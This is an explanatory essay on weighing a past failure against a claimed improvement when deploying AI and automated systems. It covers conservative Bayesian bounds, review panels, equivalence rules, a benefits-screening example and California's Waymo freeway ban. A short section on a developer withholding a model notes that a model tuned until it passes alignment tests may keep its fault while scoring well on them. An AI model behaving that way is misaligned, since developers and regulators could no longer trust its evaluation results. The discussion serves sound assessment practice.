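Planting known errors is a more direct test, and the EDPS suggests doing it regularly where it would not harm anyone. The result depends on which errors staff plant. Suppose the panel can catch 11 of the 12 misread payslips from the pilot and none of the eight errors from outdated records. It would score 92 percent on a test with only misread payslips, but its catch rate across all the pilot's errors would be 55 percent. The test should also include correct flags, because a panel that rejects everything would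 catch every planted error. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also be more careful than usual.

Staffing figures show whether careful review is possible. Three people who each work 36 hours a week can spend about six and a half minutes on each of 1,000 weekly flags, if they do nothing else. A city cannot work out how many reviewers it needs from a supplier's accuracy figure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. Even with enough staff and time, reviewers may run checks that cannot reveal the error.

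To judge whether reviewers are independent, the council can ask who appoints them, who pays them, who can dismiss them and where they get their information. The last question is easy to forget, but an outside board that sees only the supplier's documents may be less useful than city staff who can inspect the logs. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions, but two signatures on a form do not show that the second person looked at the evidence before seeing the first decision.

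A record of past halts is good evidence that someone can use the power to stop the system. A record with no halts may mean that nothing serious went wrong, that nobody noticed, or that staff were afraid to act. Frequent halts can show that staff are alert, but the EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent intervention is probably not fit for use. The record should also include the time the system stopped, because an order to pause may not take effect at once. Australia's automatic cancellations, for example, did not stop as soon as the order was given. The council could run a drill to measure the delay between the order and the last automated decision. A drill would not show whether a junior caseworker would dare to give that order, so the council should also ask what happened to anyone who gave it before.

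## How much should a claimed improvement change the estimate?

Suppose the council examines its new model and panel and becomes fairly sure that together they are no worse than the old model. It then has to combine that belief with a failed pilot and a clean trial of 20 cases. To do this with the power prior, someone has to choose how much weight to give the pilot. Littlewood and colleagues instead start from the improvement claim and ask how bad the new system could still be if the claim is only probably true.

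Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only the few probabilities that the evidence supports. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a probability for every possible error rate, and an assessor rarely has evidence for all of them. Many complete sets of beliefs will fit the stated probabilities, and the conservative method uses whichever set gives the worst result.

### The worst case before a trial

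Let p be the old system's error rate, which we assume the council knows exactly, and let c be its confidence that the new system is no worse. If the new system is no worse, its error rate is at most p. If it is worse, the council has said nothing about how much worse, so its error rate could be as high as 1, meaning an error in every case. The highest possible expected error rate is therefore:

c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

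If the old error rate was 10 percent and the council is 90 percent confident that the new system is no worse, the upper bound on the expected error rate is 0.09 + 0.10, or 19 percent. Even with that confidence, the council can't rule out an expected error rate almost twice the old one.

Of those 19 percentage points, 9 come from the old error rate and 10 from doubt about the improvement. Doubt accounts for a larger share of the bound when the old system was better. If the old system had failed only once in 1,000 cases, the bound would be 10.1 percent, about 100 times the old rate, and almost all of it would come from doubt.

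The council also doesn't know that the old rate was exactly 10 percent. Suppose it is only 97 percent sure that the rate was 15 percent or less. The bound is then 1 − (1 − 0.15) × (0.9 − 0.03), or 26 percent. We subtract the 3 percent from the council's 90 percent confidence because, in the worst case, the two doubts never overlap.

### What 20 clean cases add

The trial reduces the bound quickly at first. After n clean cases, the worst-case expected error rate is the highest value of this expression for any rate z above p:

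[c × p(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [c(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − z)ⁿ]

The terms (1 − p)ⁿ and (1 − z)ⁿ are the chances that systems with error rates p and z would pass the trial. Before the trial, the worst value of z is 100 percent. A single clean case rules that out, because a system that always errs would have failed it. After 20 clean cases, the worst value is about 14 percent. An error rate that high would raise the average, and a system with it could still have passed the trial.

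| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Bound before the trial | After 1 clean case | After 20 clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 19% | 12.4% | 10.2% |
| 70% | 37% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 25.4% | 11.2% |

With 90 percent confidence, the bound falls from 19 to about 10.2 percent. More clean cases, even a million, would bring it closer to 10 percent but never below. The council has said only that the new system is "no worse", which would be true even if it were exactly as bad as the old one. In the worst case, the council gives no probability to any error rate below 10 percent, so clean cases cannot make a lower rate more likely.

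This is an upper limit on the expected error rate, and critics would be wrong to present it as the council's best estimate. But it shows that a claim of "no worse" cannot justify an estimate below the old rate. If caseworkers wrongly flag 8 percent of claimants without a model, the claim is not enough to show that the new system will wrongly flag fewer, however confident the council is.

### What removes the floor?

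The council needs a reason to think the error rate could be well below 10 percent. Littlewood and colleagues get such a reason from the old system, if it was very reliable. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that the old software failed on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90 percent sure that its replacement is no worse. However long the replacement runs without failing, its worst-case expected failure rate will not fall below one in 1,000. If the assessor is also 50 percent sure that the old software had no faults at all, 10,000 demands without a failure lower that worst-case rate to about one in 27,000.

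A detailed set of beliefs about the old failure rate can also help if they include very low rates, even without any belief in perfection. But a lower floor remains if the assessor is less than certain of the improvement.

Neither approach helps the council, which knows that its old model made errors in 10 percent of cases but needs evidence about the new system. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) lets an assessor state a probability that a new system has met a stricter engineering target. Suppose the council has good reason to be 50 percent sure that its new system errs in at most 2 percent of cases, and is still 90 percent sure that the new system is no worse than the old one. After 20 clean cases, the worst-case expected error rate is 3.3 percent, and the floor drops from 10 to 2 percent.

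Even a little confidence in the target is enough to change the comparison with caseworkers. If the council were only 6 percent sure that the new system met the 2 percent target, 20 clean cases would lower the worst-case expected error rate to about 8 percent. But in that worst case, the true rate would still have a 73 percent chance of being 10 percent or more. A council that is more concerned about a high error rate than about the average should also consider that probability.

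Even a 6 percent belief needs a basis. In the version of the example where eight of the 20 errors came from outdated wage records, a model that read every payslip perfectly would still be wrong in 4 percent of cases. Unless the city had updated its records or the panel could work around the outdated ones, the council could not reasonably believe that the new system met a 2 percent target.

### Why the old record can be a misleading starting point

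Even when an assessor is certain that a new system is no worse than the old one, starting with the same beliefs about both systems' error rates can be optimistic rather than cautious. As in the earlier example with two possible error rates, an improvement can make a bad system harder to detect.

The shortcut of reusing beliefs about the old system can give a much lower failure estimate than the worst case. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' numerical examples, the assessor expects the old system to fail about once in 1,000 demands and is certain that the new one is no worse. After the new system handles 100,000 demands without a failure, the shortcut gives an expected rate of about nine failures per million demands, while the worst-case figure is about 26 per million, nearly three times as high. After only 1,000 demands without a failure, the two figures differ by about 6 percent, so the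 shortcut is more misleading when the new system has a longer failure-free record.

### Grounds for claiming an improvement

The bound depends on c, so the council has to ask what reason there is to think the new system is no worse. Salako and colleagues compare several kinds of reason, three of which are common in arguments about AI.

| Reason | What it supports | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
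| Developers used better methods | Systems built this way are usually no worse than older ones | This system may be an unusually bad example |
| Developers removed known defects | This system is no worse, whatever the old one's error rate was | A fix can introduce new faults |
| Developers added a safeguard | The new system fails dangerously only where the old one would have | The safeguard may not work as described |

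A supplier might show that models built with its new testing process usually have fewer errors than models built with the old one, but the council's model could still be an exception. The supplier also needs a fair comparison. When someone claims to have improved the process for updating an AI system, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for a controlled comparison with the unchanged process, using similar resources and the same starting point.

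The reason to doubt a fix is how often similar fixes have made things worse. The removal of a defect is more specific evidence, because it concerns the system in question. But even if a fix made a system no worse, that may tell us little about whether the system is safe. AECL's first repair of the Therac-25 may well have left the machine no worse, yet four more known overdoses followed.

The two reasons also have different implications when the old system has a long, good record. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) found that under the weaker claim, that the new system is probably no worse overall, more good evidence about the old system can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. In one scenario, this happened after about 500 million demands without a failure. Under that claim, the new system could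 still miss its safety target specifically if the old one was excellent, and a very long clean record makes it more likely that the old one was excellent.

The problem disappears if the probability that the new system is no worse than the old one, c, is the same whatever the old system's failure rate was. This condition is called "unconditional improvement", and a careful repair or an added safeguard can often justify assuming it. Confidence that the new system meets its target can then rise towards c as the old system runs longer without failure. If c is 95 percent, a good old record could bring that confidence close to 95 percent, but no higher, before anyone tests the new system.

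### When a safeguard can cause new failures

An added safeguard is potentially the strongest of the three reasons. Suppose the new system is the old one plus an independent monitor that can stop a dangerous action but never start one. Any dangerous failure of the new system would also have happened in the old one, so the number of dangerous failures cannot rise. This holds even if nobody knows which cases are dangerous or how common they are.

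The guarantee requires that the monitor can only make the system more cautious. Waymo's remote assistant did not meet this condition, because the taxi had stopped for the school bus and drove on after the assistant gave a wrong answer. A person who can tell a system to proceed may prevent some failures and cause others, so only data can show whether adding that person makes the system safer. Waymo could restore the guarantee for this kind of failure by letting a stopped taxi move only when both the software and the assistant judge it safe. But that might leave more taxis blocking traffic, which can also be dangerous.

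Which overrides are safe for the council depends on which harm it wants to prevent. A panel that can only cancel flags cannot add wrongful investigations, but it can let more overpayments through. A panel that can also order investigations of people the model did not flag can add both kinds of error. Suppose the old model makes 20 errors in 200 cases, and the panel corrects 12 of them but wrongly orders 15 new investigations. The total number of errors then rises from 20 to 23.

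The rest of the system also has to stay the same. The council introduced a new model along with its panel, and the new model may wrongly flag people the old one would not have flagged. Caseworkers may also check flags less carefully if they expect the panel to catch their mistakes.

Records of a safeguard's performance should show which type of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's planned movements. It can fail by blocking a safe movement or by allowing a dangerous one. They show that when records count failures without distinguishing these types, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

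Finding out which type of failure occurred can be hard. If a car brakes and does not crash, that does not show that braking was necessary. Similarly, if the panel cancels a flag and nobody investigates, the city will not learn whether the flag was correct.

### How regulators use claims of equivalence

Regulators in several industries accept a form of the "no worse" claim, but they differ in how much they allow a system to change.

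| Rule | Where it applies | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial equivalence | US medical devices | The new device is at least as safe and effective as one already legally on the market |
| Globally at least equivalent | French railways | After a change, the level of safety is at least equivalent to the level before it |
| Proven in use | Systems assessed under IEC 61508 | An identical system has worked well under identical conditions |

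In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, Shapiro estimates that about 98 percent of American medical devices that need review before sale go through substantial equivalence, and defends it as the right approach for most devices. The FDA compares a new device with an older one that has the same intended use, called the predicate. The technology may differ, but the new device must be at least as safe and effective and must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

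Comparing a new medical device to an earlier one, called the predicate, lets a company rely more on the predicate's record and less on new clinical evidence, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulatory affairs. It cites metal-on-metal hip implants, where failing to appreciate the differences between versions had disastrous effects on patients. The loss of information can also build up over several generations of devices. If each of five successive devices is 95 percent likely to be no worse than the one before, we can only be sure that the fifth is at least 75 percent likely to be no worse than the original.

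The French rule lets an operator alter a railway as long as overall safety does not fall. A change could presumably meet this rule while making one kind of accident more common. A city that adopted such a rule for benefits screening would therefore still need to check each group of claimants separately.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, is much stricter about past experience. It does not count good performance by a slightly different version or under slightly different conditions. Salako and colleagues consider it reasonable to object that this is too severe. They argue that small changes can greatly reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less so.

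The Ariane 5 rocket failure shows why the standard is so strict about conditions. Engineers reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4, believing the new rocket would be no more demanding for it. Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a famous case where such a belief was wrong. The unit's good record on the old rocket was little evidence of the conditions it would meet on the new one.

Europe's voluntary code for the most advanced general-purpose AI models also has an equivalence rule. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer need not publish a summary of its safety report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that such a model can also be exempt from independent evaluation, and that the comparison rests on benchmark results and features such as the model's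 architecture. This exemption saves repeated work when two models are alike, but it also removes an outside test that could show they are not, so the evidence of similarity has to be good.

A regulator who accepts any of these claims without allowing for doubt is treating c as 1. In the calculation, the new system is then no worse than its predecessor, however likely the claim is to be wrong. Matching the older system is also a weak standard if that system performed badly. Equalling a model that wrongly flagged 10 percent of claimants would be a poor reason for the council to deploy a new one.

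### Is the method too cautious?

The 19 percent bound allows for a system that errs in every case, which nobody on the council is likely to expect. A single case without an error rules that out, but other worst cases can seem just as unreasonable. For example, some of Salako and colleagues' calculations allow for the belief that if the old system was extremely good, the new one must be just bad enough to miss its target.

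They expect readers to object to this belief, but reply that nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. The assessor should therefore check whether the evidence supports a further statement that would rule it out. They also warn against trying several forms of the improvement claim and choosing the one with the most favourable result, which they call unethical and dangerous.

Caution can also require much more testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an example in which an assessor wants a 99 percent chance that software will handle its next 46 demands without failing. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor states only how much of that prior's probability falls into each of three ranges, the cautious method needs 46,861. An institution might reasonably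 decide that so much testing is impractical. Littlewood and colleagues accept that their estimates will sometimes be too cautious to use directly, but argue that these estimates can still show how much another estimate depends on optimistic assumptions.

A result is also cautious only for the question it was calculated to answer. The 20 clean cases lower the council's worst-case expected error rate from 19 to 10.2 percent, but its worst-case confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one stays at 90 percent. In the worst case for that second question, the new system's error rate is either exactly 10 percent or very slightly higher, and 20 cases are too few to distinguish the two. The council should decide which question matters before calculating.

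The calculations here may not be cautious enough, because they assume that cases are independent. Failures can cluster, for example when a self-driving car enters bad weather and makes several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for doubt about independence. They found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, favourable test results can eventually reduce that confidence, because a long run without failures might fall between two clusters of them.

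### Where does the confidence level come from?

A more serious objection is that the 90 percent in the council's calculation is invented. Littlewood and colleagues know of no real case where anyone has put a number on their confidence in an improvement. A supplier could choose 99 percent and a critic 50 percent, and there is no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

A supplier's past updates can provide some evidence about a new one. If the supplier has made 20 similar updates and none increased the error rate, the share of harmful updates could still be as high as 14 percent, by the same calculation as for 20 clean cases. A cautious council might therefore use 86 percent as its confidence that the new update is not harmful. It would need the supplier's full list of updates, because a list of only the successful ones would prove nothing. For a simple bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest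 50 percent as a cautious choice, because programmers who try to fix a fault are more likely to improve a system than to make it worse.

The council can also check whether the exact value of c matters. Before the trial it matters a great deal, since the bound is 10.9 percent at 99 percent confidence and 55 percent at 50 percent confidence. After 20 clean cases, the bound is 10.0 percent at the higher confidence and 11.2 percent at the lower. If the council would make the same decision at either of these last two bounds, the two sides don't need to agree on c.

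The trial makes the exact value of c less important, but the floor remains until the council assigns some probability to the new system being much better. Someone then has to justify that probability too, and a small change in it can have a large effect. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that it is still unclear how best to turn different kinds of evidence into such probabilities.

### Systems that keep changing

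Developers may update an AI system every few weeks, so the version that passed a trial may not be the one in use. A new trial after every update could be too expensive, but ignoring the updates would mean treating different systems as one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues developed their method partly for this problem, which is common with self-driving cars. A good record can carry over to the next version if there is strong reason to think the update did not make the system less safe.

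Changing the estimate after an update requires a reason specific to that update. A developer might change a car's software to make journeys faster, which does not imply that the car is safer. The council should likewise ask whether an update was meant to reduce wrongful flags or to find more overpayments, because an update that finds more overpayments may also increase wrongful flags.

When an update follows a failure, the assessor has to decide whether to restart the count. Restarting discards the failure along with the system's earlier successes, so it can be less strict than it sounds. Suppose the software in the example that needed 4,602 clean demands fails once, and engineers fix the fault. If the count restarts, the repaired software needs another 4,602 clean demands. If the assessor counts the failure and assumes that the fix changed nothing, the software needs 9,229 demands in total,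 including the one that failed.

Counting the failure is always more cautious than restarting in this example. If the software fails on its tenth demand, restarting requires 4,612 demands in total, about half as many as counting the failure. Even if it fails on its 4,602nd, restarting requires 9,204, still slightly fewer. A supplier who offers to "start again from zero" after a failure is therefore asking for a concession, and should have to show that the fix worked.

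## How should an institution decide when precedent and claimed improvement conflict?

The council in the benefits example has a failed pilot, a short clean trial and a supplier who says the system has improved. The trial is too short to outweigh the pilot unless the council gives the pilot very little weight. Regulators, companies and scholars have defended three ways of deciding in this situation.

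### Who has to prove what?

One position is that a known failure creates a presumption against deployment. The burden of proof then falls on the deployer, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Shrader-Frechette defended a presumption of this kind because the public has less information and money than producers do. California applies one to self-driving cars even before any failure. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains changes to the state's rules, refers to a ban on driving in autonomous mode on public roads except as the rules permit. A company therefore has to earn a permit, and the department does not have to prove that the company's cars are dangerous.

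Others hold that an institution should judge each system on its own current evidence. Waymo, for example, says on its safety data page that it tests every new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria before release and presents its evidence in a document called a safety case. On this view, engineers can use an old failure to decide what to test for, but it should not count against a version that passes. Anyone who takes this position must also disregard old successes, as the engineering standard IEC 61508 does when it gives no credit for the good record of a slightly different version.

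A third position is that deployment should proceed in stages, with conditions at each one. California also takes this approach, regulating testing and deployment separately and allowing the state to restrict a permit without withdrawing it. According to Sierra Daily News, the state's 2026 rules let local emergency officials order self-driving cars out of an area, and the state may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars don't leave. Supporters argue that some faults appear only in real use and that starting small limits the damage.

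The presumption is the best protection against wrongful approval, but it leads to wrongful delay when nobody specifies what evidence would rebut it. Amsterdam, for example, ruled out AI for evaluating welfare applicants after one pilot, so it will probably never learn whether a later version would have worked.

Judging only current evidence avoids that kind of delay, which matters when models improve quickly. But a supplier could then have any past failure disregarded by releasing a new version. The newest version always has the shortest record, so the council would be deciding on 20 cases.

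Deploying a system in stages reduces the harm from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claimed improvement, but the people in the first stage bear the risk, and a rare failure may not appear until later. A system can also become hard to withdraw once people depend on it. American officials authorised Microsoft's GCC High cloud service despite serious doubts, largely because agencies were already using it.

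For most decisions, an institution can combine these positions by making the deployer produce the evidence, giving most weight to results from the current version, and deploying in stages to collect more of them. The positions conflict when there is too little evidence about the current version. In that case, the presumption should prevail if the possible harm is serious and hard to undo. If mistakes are small and easy to correct, a limited first stage is usually better than a refusal.

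### How low must the error rate be?

The council needs a break-even error rate, at which the new system and the present process would cost the same. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 8 percent of claimants, and each wrongful flag costs €1,000 in claimant losses and staff time. The new system finds as many overpayments as the caseworkers do, but costs €30 more per claim because of the supplier's fee and the review panel.

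Caseworkers' errors then cost 0.08 × €1,000, or €80 per claim. If the new system's error rate is p, it costs €1,000 × p + €30 per claim. The two costs are equal when p is 5 percent. A system that wrongly flags 6 percent of claimants would make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, but the reduction would not justify its price.

If a council cares more about wrongly accused claimants and values the harm of every wrongful flag at €2,000, the break-even threshold rises to 6.5 percent, because the caseworkers' mistakes also count for more. The threshold falls if the system's mistakes do more harm than the caseworkers'. For example, if the system stops payments automatically and people need months to get them back, each of its errors might do €2,000 of harm while a caseworker's still does €1,000. The threshold is then 2.5 percent.

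In these sums, €1 of harm to a claimant counts the same as €1 of savings for the city. Many people would reject that, since the claimant did not choose the risk and has less money. The council can give harm to claimants extra weight, but it should give the same extra weight to harm its caseworkers cause.

The council must also decide how sure it wants to be. If mistakes are easy to reverse, it could approve the system when the expected error rate is below 5 percent. If they are not, it could ask for 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 5 percent. If the council ignores the pilot and uses the same uniform prior as earlier, it would need 19 clean cases to meet the first standard and 58 to meet the second.

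### How much more data does the council need?

The table uses the earlier formula for combining the pilot with newer results. It adds more error-free trial cases to the 20 the council already has.

| Weight on the pilot | Estimated error rate now | After 100 more clean cases | After 200 more clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | Just under 5% | 3.4% |
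| 1 | 9.5% | 6.5% | Just under 5% |

If the break-even error rate is 5 percent, only members who give the pilot almost no weight could approve the system now, because any weight above 0.01 puts the estimated error rate over 5 percent. Even members who ignore the pilot entirely would have to accept a 34 percent chance that the true error rate is above 5 percent.

A further 100 clean cases would persuade members who give the pilot half weight, but not those who give it full weight. However, a good system with a true error rate of 2 percent would produce 100 clean cases only 13 percent of the time, so a council that insisted on a perfect result would usually reject a system well worth having.

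A longer trial can allow some errors. With the pilot counted at full weight, ten errors in 400 further cases would give an estimate of (21 + 10) / (222 + 400), or just under 5 percent. If the pass mark were ten or fewer errors, a system with a 2 percent error rate would pass 82 percent of the time, while one with a 10 percent rate would practically never pass. The same result would satisfy every member who gives the pilot less weight, so the members would no longer need to agree on the weight.

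To see whether the trial is worth the delay, suppose the new system's error rate is either 2 or 10 percent, and the council considers both equally likely. The city screens 10,000 claims a year. Deploying the system would gain the city €300,000 a year if the rate is 2 percent and lose it €500,000 if the rate is 10 percent. Approving now would therefore lose an expected €100,000 in the first year, so refusing is better than approving.

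Testing first is better than either. The system has a 50 percent chance of being good, and a good system has an 82 percent chance of passing, so the trial is worth about 0.5 × 0.82 × €300,000, or €123,000. If it takes two months, the expected cost of the delay is €25,000, which leaves about €98,000 before the cost of running the trial. A trial half as long, allowing five errors in 200 cases, would be worth about €8,000 more after subtracting the cost of delay. But members who give the pilot full weight would accept the shorter trial's result only if there were no errors.

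The trial has this value only because its result could change the decision, so it would be worth nothing to a council that intends to refuse regardless of the result or has already signed the contract. The city can run the trial without harming anyone by letting the system screen incoming claims while caseworkers continue to make the decisions. Someone would still have to check each flag carefully enough to know whether it was wrong.

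### California's ban on freeway driving

Waymo had far more data than the council when California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports company figures showing that the cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The DMV still called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety".

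The reason was that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

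Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In June it installed software that was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car near them. The recall report describes these changes but gives no test results. According to the report, Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, while Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* pointed out that these incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

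Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. The restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The decision therefore combined a presumption against freeway driving with a return to an earlier stage of deployment. Waymo could keep driving on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo also chose to pause driverless freeway rides in other states.

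The 82 percent figure does not address the DMV's objection. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Its human crash rates exclude freeways, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The figure also measures only crashes, and Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its cars could enter closed lanes many times without a crash, and the figure would stay the same.

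Independent research supports Waymo's good general record. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. But a general crash rate doesn't measure how often the cars enter closed lanes.

Waymo's own research gives another reason not to apply its street record to freeways. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reports that Waymo found human drivers have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. If a self-driving car had half the human rate on streets and kept that same rate on freeways, its fatal crash rate there would be 15 percent higher than that of human drivers. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, said of this research that safety assessment must be "context-specific",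 as Autonomous Vehicle International reports.

Waymo's failure returned after two rounds of corrections, so another new software version is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. Supporters of Waymo could reply that the April and May failures belong to older versions because the software keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, made the same point about the company's good record, telling Fortune that the cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo pools data from its software releases because splitting them would leave less data for each.

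The incidents in the recall report and the three cars in November add up to 16 known entries into construction zones. Even if none of them led to a collision, up to 17 percent of such entries could end in one, according to the calculation used for clean trials. Several cars entered the same closures, so the entries were not independent and the record is even less reassuring. Such a collision could kill road workers, which justifies a strict threshold.

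Delay can also do harm. Waymo cites a modelling study by the research organisation RAND, which found that deploying self-driving cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a good argument against keeping self-driving cars off all roads until they are perfect, but it applies only if the cars are already safer than people, which nobody has shown for Waymo on freeways. The ban might still do some harm, for example if passengers switch to worse drivers.

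On the public evidence, the DMV's decision was reasonable because it restricted only the kind of driving that had repeatedly gone wrong. Waymo can collect the missing evidence because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To show that its cars enter closed lanes in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a closure, it would need about 3,000 encounters without such an error.

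Those encounters should include people directing traffic as well as cones and signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### When a developer withholds a model

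A company can face the same conflict over its own products. Suppose an AI developer cancels the release of a model that did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A few months later, it releases a newer model and says this one meets its standards.

The cancellation would be good evidence that the company's tests can stop a release, even when that disrupts its plans. To judge how much better the newer model is, outsiders would still need both models' results on the same alignment tests and a description of what the company changed.

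The institution would also need results from new tests, because a model that developers keep adjusting until it passes may learn to do well on those particular tests without losing the fault. A flawed version may also pass by luck if the company tests several, so the company should publish how many it tested. The withheld model should count as a precedent for the next one.

### A procedure for deciding

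An institution can prepare for such conflicts by taking its decisions in a fixed order. The council could proceed as follows.

1. State the causal pathway of the earlier failure. In the version of the example used earlier, the old model misread payslips in 12 of the 20 errors, and the city's wage records were out of date in the other eight. If nobody knows the cause, the council should write that down and assume that the failure could happen again.

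2. List the differences between the two systems, and name the step in the pathway that each one changes. The new model may read payslips better, and the panel may catch some of its mistakes. Neither corrects the wage records. The council can cross out any difference that affects no step, such as a new name for the product.

3. Fix the tests, the threshold and the stopping conditions before any new results arrive. The council could require no more than ten errors in 400 further claims. If the system passes, it could start with 1,000 live claims and pause as soon as staff confirm the 51st wrongful flag. A system with a 10 percent error rate would reach that limit after about 500 claims.

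4. Have someone independent check the work. The council should choose and pay this person, who needs access to the original files as well as the supplier's summary. The checker should confirm that the pathway fits the evidence, that the trial claims are typical, and that staff have counted the errors correctly.

5. Decide, record the reasons and set a date for review. The record should include the weight each member gave to the pilot, any objections, and the evidence that would change the decision.

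The second step would change the council's plans before the trial began. Unless the panel has better information, it should expect the outdated wage records alone to cause an error rate of about 4 percent. That is below the break-even rate, but a system with that error rate would fail the 400-case test more than nine times in ten. The city should update its records before the trial, which might also help its caseworkers.

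The third step prevents either side from changing the standard after seeing the result. Otherwise, supporters could extend a failed trial until the numbers looked better, and critics could demand another 400 cases after a pass. If the system fails, the supplier should have to identify a cause and change something before the system gets another trial. Members should also agree on what they would do if an error revealed a serious new problem, such as a model that flags only people with foreign bank accounts. A low error count should not oblige the council to approve such a system.

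The full procedure would be excessive for a tool that sorts letters by subject, if staff can quickly move a misplaced letter. A page of notes and a test on old letters might be enough. The effort should grow with the number of people affected, the harm each mistake does and the difficulty of reversing it.

The council should not approve the benefits system for deployment yet. It should first update the wage records and run the 400-case trial, then apply the limit it set in advance. If the system fails and the council refuses it, a later council can use the written reasons to check whether a new proposal addresses them. For example, if the council refused this system because it misread payslips, that would be a poor reason to reject a later system that does not read payslips.
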